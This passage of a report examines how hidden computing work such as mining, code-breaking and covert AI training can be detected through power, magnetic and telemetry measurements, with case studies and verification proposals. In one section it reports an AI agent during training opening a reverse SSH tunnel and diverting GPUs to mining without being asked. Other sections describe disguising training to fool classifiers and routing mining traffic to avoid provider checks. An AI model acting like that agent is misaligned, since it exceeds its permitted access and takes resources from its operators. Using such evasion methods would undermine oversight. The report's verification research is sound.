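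The size of such a disturbance would depend on how many mines took part. At 3,500 watts each, the 10,000 machines in the senators' typical facility draw 35 megawatts, which a regional grid can lose without much trouble. The Times identified Chinese-owned or Chinese-operated mines in at least 12 states that together used as much energy as 1.5 million homes. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so the total is about 1,800 megawatts, or roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. But these mines are spread over several separate grids, and an attacker would have to control nearly all of them to cut that much demand. Schwartz also describes contracts under which miners switch off and sell power back to the grid when demand is high, so the first minute of an attack might look like a normal response to prices.

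Bitmain told Bloomberg it was "unequivocally false" that it could control machines remotely, and said it knew of no Operation Red Sunset. It attributed earlier seizures to routine checks for the Federal Communications Commission, which it said had found nothing unusual. Its denial of remote control can be true of current machines even though the company once shipped Antbleed. American Bitcoin, a mining company co-founded by Eric Trump, also defended the hardware. It had bought 16,000 Bitmain machines for $314 million in August 2025, and said its own extensive security tests had found no vulnerability that would allow remote access. It had an obvious interest in that result, and The Block gives no details of the tests.

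An engineer who takes a mining machine apart can find things that an inspector on a tour cannot, because the inspector sees the same metal box with two fans whether or not it has a modem inside. The engineer can look for parts that mining does not require, such as a radio, a modem or extra storage. They can copy the firmware from the memory chips and read it, as the finders of Antbleed read the published code. They can also put the machine on an isolated network, record every address it tries to contact and send it forged commands to see which ones it obeys. Finally, they can dissolve the packaging of the hashing chips and compare the circuits under a microscope with what hashing requires.

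But a teardown's result applies only to the machines investigators opened. If a manufacturer or a spy agency had altered one machine in every hundred, investigators would need to open about 300, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If a shipment of 10,000 contained only one altered machine, they would need to open 9,500 for the same chance. The owner, or anyone who has taken over the update process, can also replace the firmware after a machine has cleared customs. Finding a flaw doesn't prove intent, because programmers leave openings by accident, and a forgotten maintenance feature can look exactly like a deliberate back door. A teardown can show that remote control is possible, but investigators need network logs or a witness to show that anyone used it.

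No result of the inquiry appears to have come out in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the teardown findings were unpublished because the investigation was ongoing, while The Block described the investigation's status as unclear. The most recent official document is a letter of 26 March 2026 from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the Secretary of Commerce (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren asked what the department was doing about Bitmain and whether the company's ties to the Trump family had influenced the department's decisions. She also noted that Commerce blacklisted Sophgo, a Bitmain affiliate, in January 2025. Commerce did so because of Sophgo's part in China's efforts to make advanced chips, not because of how mining machines behaved.

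Warren's technical case against the miners relies on Bloomberg's reporting and on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which took its account of the back doors from the Times. The Times also drew on Microsoft's report for its account of Cheyenne. Four prominent documents therefore contain much less independent evidence than they seem to. The publicly known grounds for suspicion are still the 2017 code and the mines' ownership and location.

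### A locked room in San Francisco

There is better evidence of what hidden equipment was for in a case that did not involve mining. In 2002 and 2003 the telephone company AT&T built a secure room, 641A, in its building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. Mark Klein, a technician there, worked on the fibre-optic cables that carried internet traffic on the floor above. He found that a cabinet of optical splitters divided the light in the cables linking AT&T's network to those of other internet companies, so that half continued to its destination and half went down to room 641A.

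A splitter of this kind needs no power and no software. Each half of the beam carries all the data, but more faintly, so the room received a full copy of the traffic while the senders and receivers noticed nothing. Ordinary technicians could not enter the room. Managers had told Klein that the National Security Agency (NSA) was interviewing a colleague for a special job, and this colleague later worked there.

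Klein also had documents. AT&T's instructions to its technicians showed which circuits to connect to the splitters, and an equipment list for the room included a Narus traffic analyser, which could examine the content of internet traffic at high speed. Klein retired in 2004 and took the papers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the group that had built the DES machine. The foundation sued AT&T in January 2006. Its expert witness, J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser on internet technology to the Federal Communications Commission, concluded from the documents that the arrangement was suited to large-scale surveillance and was much more than AT&T would have needed for its own security.

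The deciding clue was the wiring, which Klein followed to learn that the servers in the room were receiving a copy of other people's communications. The equipment could also have been used for ordinary data processing, since the servers were commercial products and companies used similar traffic analysers for billing and finding faults. A current probe on the rack would have shown a computer processing a stream of data, but not whose data it was.

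But Klein knew only what went into the room, not what the machines selected or where it went afterwards. Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, which ended the case against AT&T. In a related lawsuit against the NSA, a federal judge ruled in February 2015 that Klein could not establish the content, function or purpose of the room from independent knowledge. By then the government had acknowledged the general practice. A 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described how the NSA collected communications from the internet's main cables with the compelled help of the companies that ran them, but it did not discuss room 641A.

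A technician with months of access to the building, copies of the wiring plans and an expert to interpret them could therefore persuade most readers, but not a court, of what a room was for, while an inspector on a one-day tour would have seen only a locked door.

### A warm building in the West Midlands

In May 2021 police in England made the opposite mistake when they relied on evidence from outside a building and took a bitcoin mine for a cannabis farm. West Midlands Police had received a tip about a unit on an industrial estate at Great Bridge, near Birmingham. People visited at all hours, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone picked up a strong source of heat. When officers raided the unit, they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin.

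The physical measurements were sound. Growers use powerful lamps which, like computers, turn nearly all their electricity into heat inside the building. A hundred older mining machines at 1,400 watts each give off 140 kilowatts, about as much as 230 grow lamps at 600 watts. Both run for long hours and need ventilation to remove the heat. A thermal camera shows a roof's temperature, which would be the same for either source.

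The guess was still reasonable. A clue that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't change the odds between them. Police in the area had found many cannabis farms, and the sergeant in charge believed this was only the second cryptocurrency mine they had come across. If there had been 50 farms for every mine, a raid based on heat alone would have been right 98% of the time. In a district full of miners, the same drone image would be much weaker evidence of a cannabis farm.

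Readings over time could have helped distinguish a miner from a grower, because growers commonly give flowering plants 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, while a miner has no reason to stop at night. A meter on the supply might have shown the difference, but the operators had bypassed it. The electricity company confirmed that the connection was illegal. Mining was legal, so the offence police had discovered was the theft of thousands of pounds' worth of electricity. Nobody was in the building, and police made no arrests at the time. Officers identified the workload only after they forced their way in and saw machines made for mining. A hundred GPU servers would have given off the same heat, but officers could not have told by looking at them what the servers were running.

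### Mining on Alibaba's training servers

A computer's owners can also be unaware of what it is running. In late 2025, researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba were training ROME, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. According to the model's technical report, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the training servers one morning. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining.

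The researchers first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals during several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its records of the model's activity, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from the server to an outside computer that lets that computer reach the server despite the firewall. The researchers also found that the agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining. The agent had not been told to do either. They attributed the behaviour to the training process, which had left the agent free to take actions unrelated to its task.

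The network alerts showed that mining was probably going on, and the matching timestamps showed that the agent had started it. Without the timestamps, the team might have spent weeks looking for a hacker. Power readings would have been less useful, because the servers were supposed to be busy and a GPU stays busy when it switches from training to mining.

The short account omits the currency, the amount mined and the GPU time lost, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was an unfinished attempt lasting a few minutes or a sustained operation. The team also had advantages that no outside verifier can expect. It owned the model and had complete records of the model's actions, and the firewall belonged to a company with every reason to help. If Alibaba had wanted to mine on those servers, it could have set its firewall to ignore the traffic.

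### How cloud companies detect mining

Most large cloud companies now routinely do what Alibaba's firewall did. Criminals who break into a customer's account often rent as many machines as they can and mine cryptocurrency on them until someone notices the bill. Google reported in November 2021 that intruders had done this kind of mining on 86% of 50 recently compromised accounts. In more than half the cases, they had downloaded the mining program within 22 seconds of breaking in. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one group's victims paid about $53 in cloud charges for every dollar the group mined.

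Providers look first at network connections. Most miners belong to a pool, a group that shares the work and the rewards. The pool's server periodically sends each machine a new task, and the machine sends back its best results as proof that it is working. These messages are too small for providers to detect mining from the amount of traffic, but they can detect it from the server's address. Amazon's GuardDuty service checks the addresses that a customer's machines look up or contact against a list of addresses associated with cryptocurrency. Google and Microsoft run similar checks. A miner can avoid these checks by sending the traffic through an unlisted computer, preferably over an encrypted connection.

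A second method is to search the machine's memory. A cloud customer normally rents a virtual machine, a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The provider divides up the server using a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the virtual machines. Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection uses the hypervisor to read the customer's memory and compares it with fingerprints of known mining programs and patterns typical of mining code. The customer does not have to install anything, and an intruder who has taken over the virtual machine cannot switch the scan off. But the scan can miss a mining program that has been rewritten, and it cannot read memory that the processor keeps encrypted against the provider.

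Processors can provide a third kind of evidence, because they count events such as completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in nearby memory. In 2021 Microsoft and the chip maker Intel used these counters to add a mining detector to Microsoft's security software for business computers. A machine-learning model looks for the repetitive pattern of mining. Disguising the program's code does little to prevent detection, because the program still has to compute the hash function over and over. This method comes closer than the others to recognising the computation itself.

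Finally, the provider can see how the customer behaves. Microsoft has advised companies to watch for sudden requests to raise their limits, for GPU machines in regions where they have never worked, and for many machines starting at once. In some attacks it saw, victims ran up more than $300,000 in charges. None of these signs is specific to mining, since a start-up preparing to train a model might do all three in the same week. Providers therefore combine them with other evidence or ask the customer.

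They have to ask about purpose in any case, because an alert that a machine is mining does not show whether a thief or the paying customer started it. Amazon therefore tells customers in its documentation that if they mine on purpose, they can expect the alert and suppress it. For years it was reasonable to guess that mining on rented machines was theft, because rent cost more than the coins were worth. That guess became less safe in May 2026, when Pearl miners paid to rent the cheaper GPUs on vast.ai and filled them.

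These methods work as well as they do because a miner who wants to be paid promptly has to keep reporting to somebody outside, usually at a published address and in a standard format. Most other work doesn't require this. A training run can go on for months without contacting anyone outside the data centre, and a password cracker needs to send only one message, when it succeeds. Pearl's arithmetic resembles AI, but its pool traffic would still identify it as mining, so the provider would be recognising the miner's dealings with the pool rather than the computation.

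Because the provider, not the tenant, runs the host machine, some proposals for AI rules would have cloud companies keep records of their customers' computing.

### The cases nobody has found

These cases became public because someone chose to disclose them. Klein decided to speak after he retired. The ROME team chose to include an embarrassing incident in a technical report. West Midlands Police publicised their raid partly because the result was so odd, and a raid that found the expected cannabis would hardly have made the news abroad. Other technicians have presumably kept quiet, and other companies have probably dealt with similar incidents without telling anyone.

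A few published discoveries therefore cannot show how often hidden work is found. Three exposed operations could be three out of four or three out of 4,000. The cases also cannot show which clue works best. The ROME incident involved network alerts because a firewall was monitoring the network, and a mining operation or cipher search that sent nothing out would not have triggered them. Google's figure of 86% has the same weakness, because mining is easy to notice and shows up on the victim's bill, while an intruder who quietly copied files may never have been counted.

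Nobody publishes lists of false alarms either, such as warm buildings that contained no mining machines, or virtual machines that contacted a mining address for some reason other than mining. The MineOne and Bitmain cases can't be counted as either correct or false alarms, because no one has published evidence that the machines spied or an inspection thorough enough to clear them.

Whoever correctly identified the work in these cases already had access. Klein had a job in the building, and Alibaba's team owned the servers. Only the police started from outside, and they were wrong about the work until they went in. This fits what one would expect from the hardware, but three cases are too few to prove it, and an intelligence agency that identified a workload from outside would probably keep that secret. Measuring how often a clue misleads requires collecting it from many machines whose workloads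 are already known.

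## Laboratory tests that sort unknown work into kinds

In the laboratory, researchers run known programs on a computer, record its current, magnetic field or internal readings, and test whether software can recognise the kind of program from the recording alone. In the best recent tests on GPUs, the software is right about 97 or 98% of the time when nobody has disguised the work. These tests cover AI training thoroughly and mining fairly well, but they leave out code-breaking, and they cover surveillance only in that some of the tested programs could also be used for it.

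### Why programs leave different traces

A chip uses more power when more of its circuits are switching. It draws a lot of current when a program keeps its arithmetic units supplied with data, and less when the program is waiting for memory. Most programs alternate between these two states, and the timing depends on the calculation.

Training produces a distinctive pattern in the current because each step ends with a parameter update. In the forward and backward passes, the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. In the update, it fetches each parameter and a few related numbers, performs about a dozen operations on them and writes the results back. For a model with 14 billion parameters, that might mean moving 200 gigabytes. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update would take about 40 milliseconds, although the arithmetic alone would take only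 a few. The current dips during the update at every step, and inference has no equivalent. Gargiulo and Kulp also broke the current down into its component frequencies. Nearly all the variation was below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of a training step differed most clearly below 200.

Mining is steadier, so a slow meter shows an almost constant load, but a faster instrument can pick up the repeated hashing. In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) attached a magnetic sensor to the outside of a computer and found a sharp peak near 1,500 cycles a second when its GTX 1080 Ti GPU was mining. Graphics, physics simulation, video decryption and AI training on the same card produced no such peak.

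They traced the peak to how a GPU divides its work. The chip starts mining attempts in large batches, and each new batch causes a small pulse in the current. A GTX 1080 Ti has 28 processing blocks, each with about 65,500 registers, which hold numbers in use. If an attempt needs 80 registers, a block has room for 819 attempts, but the chip handles attempts in groups of 32, so the block runs 800. A full batch is therefore 28 × 800 = 22,400 attempts. At 33 million attempts a second, the chip starts 1,473 batches a second, which matches the observed peak.

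The peak disappeared when the researchers removed either the hashing or the memory reading from the mining program. The currencies they tested use functions that need a lot of memory, unlike bitcoin's, so the same peak might not appear on a GPU mining bitcoin.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each recording to a category. Researchers cut the recordings into short windows and reduce each window to a list of numbers, called features. These might include how much the current varies, how regularly it repeats and what fraction of the window is quiet. The researchers then give the classifier many of these lists, each labelled with the correct category, and it searches for combinations of features that separate the categories.

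Most of the studies here used a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the quiet fraction is above 10%. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the data, and the final answer is the category that the most trees predict.

A classifier's score depends heavily on which recordings the researchers keep back for the test. If its examples include a recording of a particular language model being trained, it may correctly classify another recording of that model from something peculiar to it, such as the length of its training steps, without having learned anything general about training. A verifier would constantly encounter models that nobody had recorded before, so a fairer test withholds every recording of some models and scores the classifier only on those.

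Even then, different kinds of training can look different. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested a classifier whose only examples were training runs of Llama, a family of language models. It correctly placed training runs of another family, Qwen, close to those examples and inference further away. But it also placed the training of an image-recognition model further away, and it placed BERT, an older type of language model, near the boundary. A verifier who wanted to catch all AI training would need examples of many kinds.

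In an early experiment, Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one power sensor on a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran a set of scientific test programs 50 times each. The classifier identified three of the programs perfectly. It did badly on programs whose current hardly changed, and it caught only 3% of the examples of one, often confusing it with EP, a program that carries out many independent calculations. Password guessing works the same way, so it might also be hard to identify with a slow sensor.

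The classifier could identify only the programs it was trained on. Copos and Peisert also simulated a shared rack by adding recordings together, and average accuracy fell as the number of jobs rose. A whole-site meter has the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Mining was the first test case

Much of the early work aimed to catch criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues detected mining with the processor's event counters, known as hardware performance counters (HPC), two years before Microsoft and Intel put a similar detector into a product. On two laptops, they recorded 28 counts ten times a second while the main processor either mined one of 11 currencies or did one of 11 ordinary jobs, such as encoding video, running a game or handling a Skype call.

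Their random forest distinguished mining from the other jobs with at least 99.9% accuracy on both laptops, and five seconds of data worked almost as well as thirty. It also recognised bitcoin mining by programs that were not in its training data. But a forest trained on one processor model was useless on another. Counters in the main processor also miss much of what a GPU does. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which these counters detected mining on the main processor with 96% accuracy but were not enough to detect mining on a GPU.

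Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the GPU's magnetic field with a sensor that cost about $3. They recorded 14 GPU models while mining and while running up to 80 other tasks. Of those tasks, 36 kept the GPU more than 99% busy, so the classifier could not distinguish them from mining by GPU use alone. From recordings of about one second, it detected 98.6% of mining on average, with a false-alarm rate below 0.7% on every GPU model. In a room with more than 30 other servers, the sensor detected 97.4% of mining with no false alarms.

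Those results are for GPU models in the classifier's training data. When it was trained on the GTX 1080 Ti alone and tested on the other 13 models, average detection fell to 83.3%, with a low of 49% on the worst model. An observer who knows the GPU model therefore has a considerable advantage, and an inspector can often read it from a label.

### A current probe on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp studied AI training. They recorded 17 openly available language models, with between 4 and 21 billion parameters, during inference and three types of training. They made ten recordings of each model in each mode, reloading the model every time. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle GPU. In total, they made 930 recordings, each five seconds long.

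The classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if it does, then decides whether that work is training or inference. It uses 30 features, none of which depends on the strength of the current. The probe registers only changes in the current, so it could not have measured the GPU's average power anyway. On models it had not been trained on, the classifier sorted 97% of recordings correctly into the three categories. Training accounted for 510 of the 930 recordings, so a classifier that always chose "training" would have scored 55%.

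When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the data from ten million readings a second to about 38,000, accuracy fell only to 95%. A much slower instrument would therefore have done almost as well, which is encouraging for anyone who would have to buy thousands of probes and store their data.

For each model, training and inference used the same amount of text at a time, so the classifier could not rely on a difference in job size. But all of the inference was prefill, the reading of a prompt, rather than decode, the slower writing of the answer. Memory speed usually limits decode, as it does the parameter update in training, so decode might be harder to tell from training.

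Every training recording also contained at least one complete update. A verifier who recorded five seconds at random from a run with longer steps might not capture a complete one. All the measurements came from a single H200, and Gargiulo and Kulp say they have not yet established whether the method works on other chips.

### Telemetry from nine kinds of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari sampled data less often, but from far more varied hardware. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were neither. The last group included 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of mining, 36 of rendering or video processing and 34 of idle GPUs. The classifier used 166 features for each window, derived from the nine telemetry signals.

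The researchers also tested whether a verifier could recognise training solely from the ratio of operations performed to bytes fetched from memory, which is high in training. On one model of GPU, they tried 286 set-ups that were not training, mostly different forms of inference, and 101 of them had ratios within the range for training. The verifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

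With 30-second windows, the classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five-second windows were almost as accurate. The 98.2% figure is for runs that were not in the classifier's training data, though other runs of the same programs may have been. In a stricter test on ordinary, undisguised work, the researchers withheld one program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6%.

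The classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar chips depended on which chips it had been trained on. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. When trained on a single data-centre model, it was still more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models. But when trained on only one consumer graphics card, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

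Rahman and Tajdari consider this last weakness irrelevant to governance because a regulator could gather examples from many kinds of chip. Their argument is reasonable for NVIDIA's GPUs, but they did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon, whose telemetry may differ. A country trying to avoid monitoring might well use its own chips.

The scale was also small compared with the training runs that worry governments. Every run used at most eight GPUs on a single server, and the largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. They expect communication between servers to make a large run easier to recognise, but they have not tested this. They had no recordings of an inference service answering many users at once, which is probably the most common innocent workload in an AI data centre.

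### Who controls the instrument

Telemetry is much easier to collect. NVIDIA's GPUs already produce it, and reading it once a second does not noticeably slow the work. It includes memory use, which a current probe cannot measure directly. Software that programmers use to find faults gives more detailed readings, but Rahman and Tajdari cite a study in which it added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours.

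The operator could falsify telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari assume in their tests that nobody does. To make that assumption safe, they would want hardware that stops the operator's software from changing the readings, a cryptographic signature on the readings as they leave the machine, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project proposal that follows on from their study, acknowledges that an operator could insert false readings and plans to add separate physical sensors.

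An independent probe avoids this problem because the operator would have to change the work itself to change the current. But somebody has to open the machine, fit the probe and make sure nobody tampers with it. Gargiulo and Kulp think this would probably require the regulator to maintain monitoring on site. Telemetry may be enough for a cloud company checking its tenants. A government checking a rival state has much more reason to insist on a probe, though the rival is also much more likely to refuse one.

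The two kinds of measurement can also check each other. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a household smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own power figures for 49 programs. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer's other parts used about 68 to 80 watts, but they used 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguised training programs. Only the plug's readings included this extra power. A plug that measured a whole rack would be less sensitive because its reading would combine the power used by many jobs.

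### Training in disguise

Both teams also tried to disguise training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise. To imitate an operator who invents a new disguise, they withheld each family in turn while the classifier learned from the others. On average it detected 92.2% of the disguised training. The average was 95.2% when they excluded disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. In the hardest case it detected 43%. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time, and it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs.

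Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises with their probe, making another 680 recordings. When they trained a classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, its detection rate was at least 99% in three cases. In the hardest case, the rate ranged from 48 to 88% across the 17 models. Adding a rule that checks directly for the dip in current during a parameter update raised the rate to at least 98%. The rule produced some extra false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set it.

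The two teams used different programs, chips and classifiers, so their rates are not directly comparable and don't show whether the probe is better at catching disguises. Four disguises are also a small sample of what a determined operator might try. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's speed helps, and they needed only five seconds of data.

Hiding the work made training 28 to 69% slower than ordinary fine-tuning on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At the upper end, an operator would need more than three times as many chips to finish in the same time, and would have to explain what they were all for.

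Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will always limit how well an operator can disguise training. Training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text, because training includes a backward pass. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time but cannot avoid it. However, a verifier can't infer training from the energy total alone, because an honest operator could have used the same energy to run about three times as much inference.

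A classifier must also handle disguises its designers did not anticipate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the alternative of comparing a GPU's current with recordings of the work its operator has declared.

### The workloads missing from the tests

Of mining, code-breaking and surveillance, these studies tested only mining as a category in its own right.

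| Workload | What researchers tested |
|---|---|
| Mining | Many currencies, by Gangwal and colleagues on main processors and by Xiao and colleagues on GPUs; 36 runs by Rahman and Tajdari; none by Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Password guessing | No identified tests |
| Mathematical attacks on ciphers | No identified tests |
| Surveillance | No tests of surveillance as such; Rahman and Tajdari included speech transcription and image recognition as inference |
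| AI training | Extensive tests by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari |

Rahman and Tajdari put their 36 mining runs in the same category as rendering, scientific computing and idle machines. Their classifier can distinguish mining from training, but its overall accuracy does not measure whether it can distinguish mining from other work in that category, such as weather forecasting. The magnetic sensor and the processor counters are better evidence that an observer can recognise mining itself.

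Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads are mostly basic operations such as sorting, copying memory and multiplying matrices. One multiplies a large table of mostly zeros by a list of numbers. Engineers do this to simulate bridges, and code-breakers do a version of it in one stage of factoring very large numbers. Correctly labelling the workload "non-AI" would not show whether an engineer or a code-breaker was running it. Pearl mining, which is mainly matrix multiplication, would also be awkward to classify, and neither team tested it.

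Xiao and colleagues list five of their 80 ordinary tasks under "cryptography" but do not name them. These five could be routine encryption or hashing, so they are not evidence that the sensor can recognise code-breaking. Password guessing might be particularly hard for a mining detector to distinguish from mining. Litecoin, one of the currencies that Gangwal and colleagues tested, uses scrypt, a function designed to turn passwords into encryption keys. Someone guessing passwords protected by scrypt would run much the same calculation as a Litecoin miner, so the detector might raise the same alarm.

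A larger set of recordings would not solve the problem for surveillance, because "inference" is the correct label for a transcription program no matter whose speech it transcribes.

### When training is rare, most alarms are false

To judge how likely a flagged GPU is to be training, a verifier needs to know more than the classifier's accuracy. The likelihood also depends on how common each possible explanation is, as it did for the warm building in the West Midlands.

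Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier flags 98.9% of training (its recall) and mistakenly flags 3.06% of other work (its false-alarm rate). Suppose a verifier uses it to monitor 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are training. It would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the 402 flagged GPUs would be training.

The result changes a great deal with the assumed share, while the classifier stays the same:

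| GPUs training, out of 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |

In the laboratory, 62% of the runs were training, and 97.4% of the alarms were correct. The alarms would be nearly as reliable at an AI company that used half its chips for training, but less useful, because everybody would already expect to find training there. They would be least reliable at a site that is supposed to do no training, which is where a verifier most needs them.

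Continuous monitoring increases the number of false alarms. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. If 3.06% of them set off an alarm at random, each GPU running legitimate work would cause about 88 false alarms a day. A practical system would have to wait for several suspicious windows before alerting anyone.

Waiting for a second alarm helps a lot if the classifier's errors are independent. In the example with 100 GPUs training, requiring two separate alarms would flag 98 of them and only 9 GPUs that were not training, so 91% of the flagged GPUs would be training. But the errors are probably not independent, because an inference program that resembles training now will probably still resemble it a minute later. A different kind of evidence, such as a current probe or the operator's records, would be more useful than a second reading from the same classifier.

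Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that the work is training, and the verifier chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. The researchers expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms and a cloud company to accept fewer, since the company would not want to keep accusing its customers.

A large training run would also produce alarms on hundreds or thousands of GPUs at once, so a verifier interested only in large runs could ignore isolated alarms. This would work less well if an inference service looked like training, because it might set off false alarms on all of its GPUs at once.

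## Laboratory tests that check an operator's declaration against power draw

A verifier who already has the operator's declaration can check whether the machine is doing the declared work. This is a narrower test than a classifier's, which has to identify the work from scratch.

Checking declared work makes training harder to hide, because disguised training has to look like one particular program running on one particular machine. A classifier is easier to get past, since there are many ways for training to look unlike the training in the classifier's examples.

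Scher and Thiergart suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors would confirm which program a chip was running and record the chip's power draw or network traffic while it ran. After their access ended, they would keep measuring and investigate anything that didn't match the recordings. They might not need many recordings, because a large share of AI chips probably spend their time on a few kinds of inference.

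The temporary access is awkward because the inspectors would see valuable code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the inspectors might have to live on site, with limits on their communication home, until what they had learned was out of date. Baker and colleagues proposed that the verifier make the recordings on its own hardware instead. That would expose less, but the recordings would then have to match the operator's chips at another site.

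The operator could keep its data private during the check. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to draw power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record its power draw while it answers harmless questions. For the same reason, the check would not show what the model is being used for.

### A detector that has seen only permitted work

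Kimpson tested the idea in November 2026 on a single NVIDIA H200, with a current probe clamped around its supply cables. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. Many of the runs were long enough to test a detector as a continuous monitor, unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings.

All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The prohibited work was training, which Kimpson ran both openly and in five disguised forms. In two of these, the GPU also ran inference, either alternating with training or at the same time. The other three changed the timing of the training steps or limited the GPU's power.

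Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, calculated 25 features for each, and gave the detector only windows of declared work. The detector was an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random until each window is on its own. Unusual windows tend to be isolated after fewer splits than typical ones, so the average number of splits gives a score for how unusual a window is. This method needs no examples of what training looks like.

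The verifier also needs a threshold above which a score counts as too unusual. Kimpson recorded more declared work on another day and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of the windows in those recordings exceeded. The reference consists of these recordings and the ones used to build the forest.

The detector flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other disguises. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows. Kimpson measured most of the detection rates on development-stage data, so they are weaker evidence than the results from a separate test day.

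On the test day, the detector ran as a monitor and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows, which started one second apart. Kimpson had inserted bursts of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, into the declared inference. The recordings captured 188 of these episodes in full, and the detector found all of them. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted these as found only if the detector was mostly quiet between episodes.

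The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only 28 minutes of that time. The false alarm came while the GPU was idle. There were none during the 28 minutes of decode, but that is too short a period to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would add up to about 27,000 a day across 10,000 GPUs.

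For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on labelled examples from the same GPU. It did nearly as well against most disguises, but caught only 76% of the windows in one run with irregular timing and raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. Classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings did worse. One labelled all of the declared prefill as training, and another completely missed one of the three side-by-side runs. The two sets of recordings differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but a verifier using a ready-made classifier would not have known which mistake to expect.

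### An alarm means "undeclared"

An alarm from Kimpson's detector shows that the GPU is doing something missing from the reference, but not what it is doing. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The classifier flagged nothing, because it was designed to detect training and there was none.

Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 on the detector, so a higher score did not indicate that training was more likely. The detector also flagged a run of a training program that calculated every update to the model but discarded each one, and so produced no trained model.

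The non-AI work consisted of matrix multiplication, operations that mostly move data through memory, and programs that repeated in a regular rhythm. Kimpson did not include mining or code-breaking. Both would probably set off the alarm, since neither has much in common with a language model writing text, but the alarm would be the same for a bitcoin miner, a password cracker or a weather forecast. To tell them apart, the verifier would need a classifier trained on the right examples or a way to inspect the program.

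The method might be more useful to an operator who admits to mining. An inspector could record the power draw of the declared mining program and then watch for departures from it. This could help with Pearl, since earning its coins does not rule out training. The check would work only if the miner kept running the same program, and Kimpson did not test this use.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, a discrepancy that inspectors must investigate but that may have an innocent explanation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. An alarm could also occur if a company replaced its chatbot with a new model that drew current differently, because the old recordings would no longer match. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again whenever the operator introduces a new type of work, so "temporary"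 access could become fairly regular at a company that releases a model every few months.

### When the reference is wrong

The reference is the detector's only source of information about the declared work, and an error in it can make the detector fail in two very different ways. If inspectors leave out some of the declared work, the detector flags that work as suspicious. In one test, Kimpson made a reference from decode alone, and the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. Such a detector is useless, but the verifier can see at once that something is wrong.

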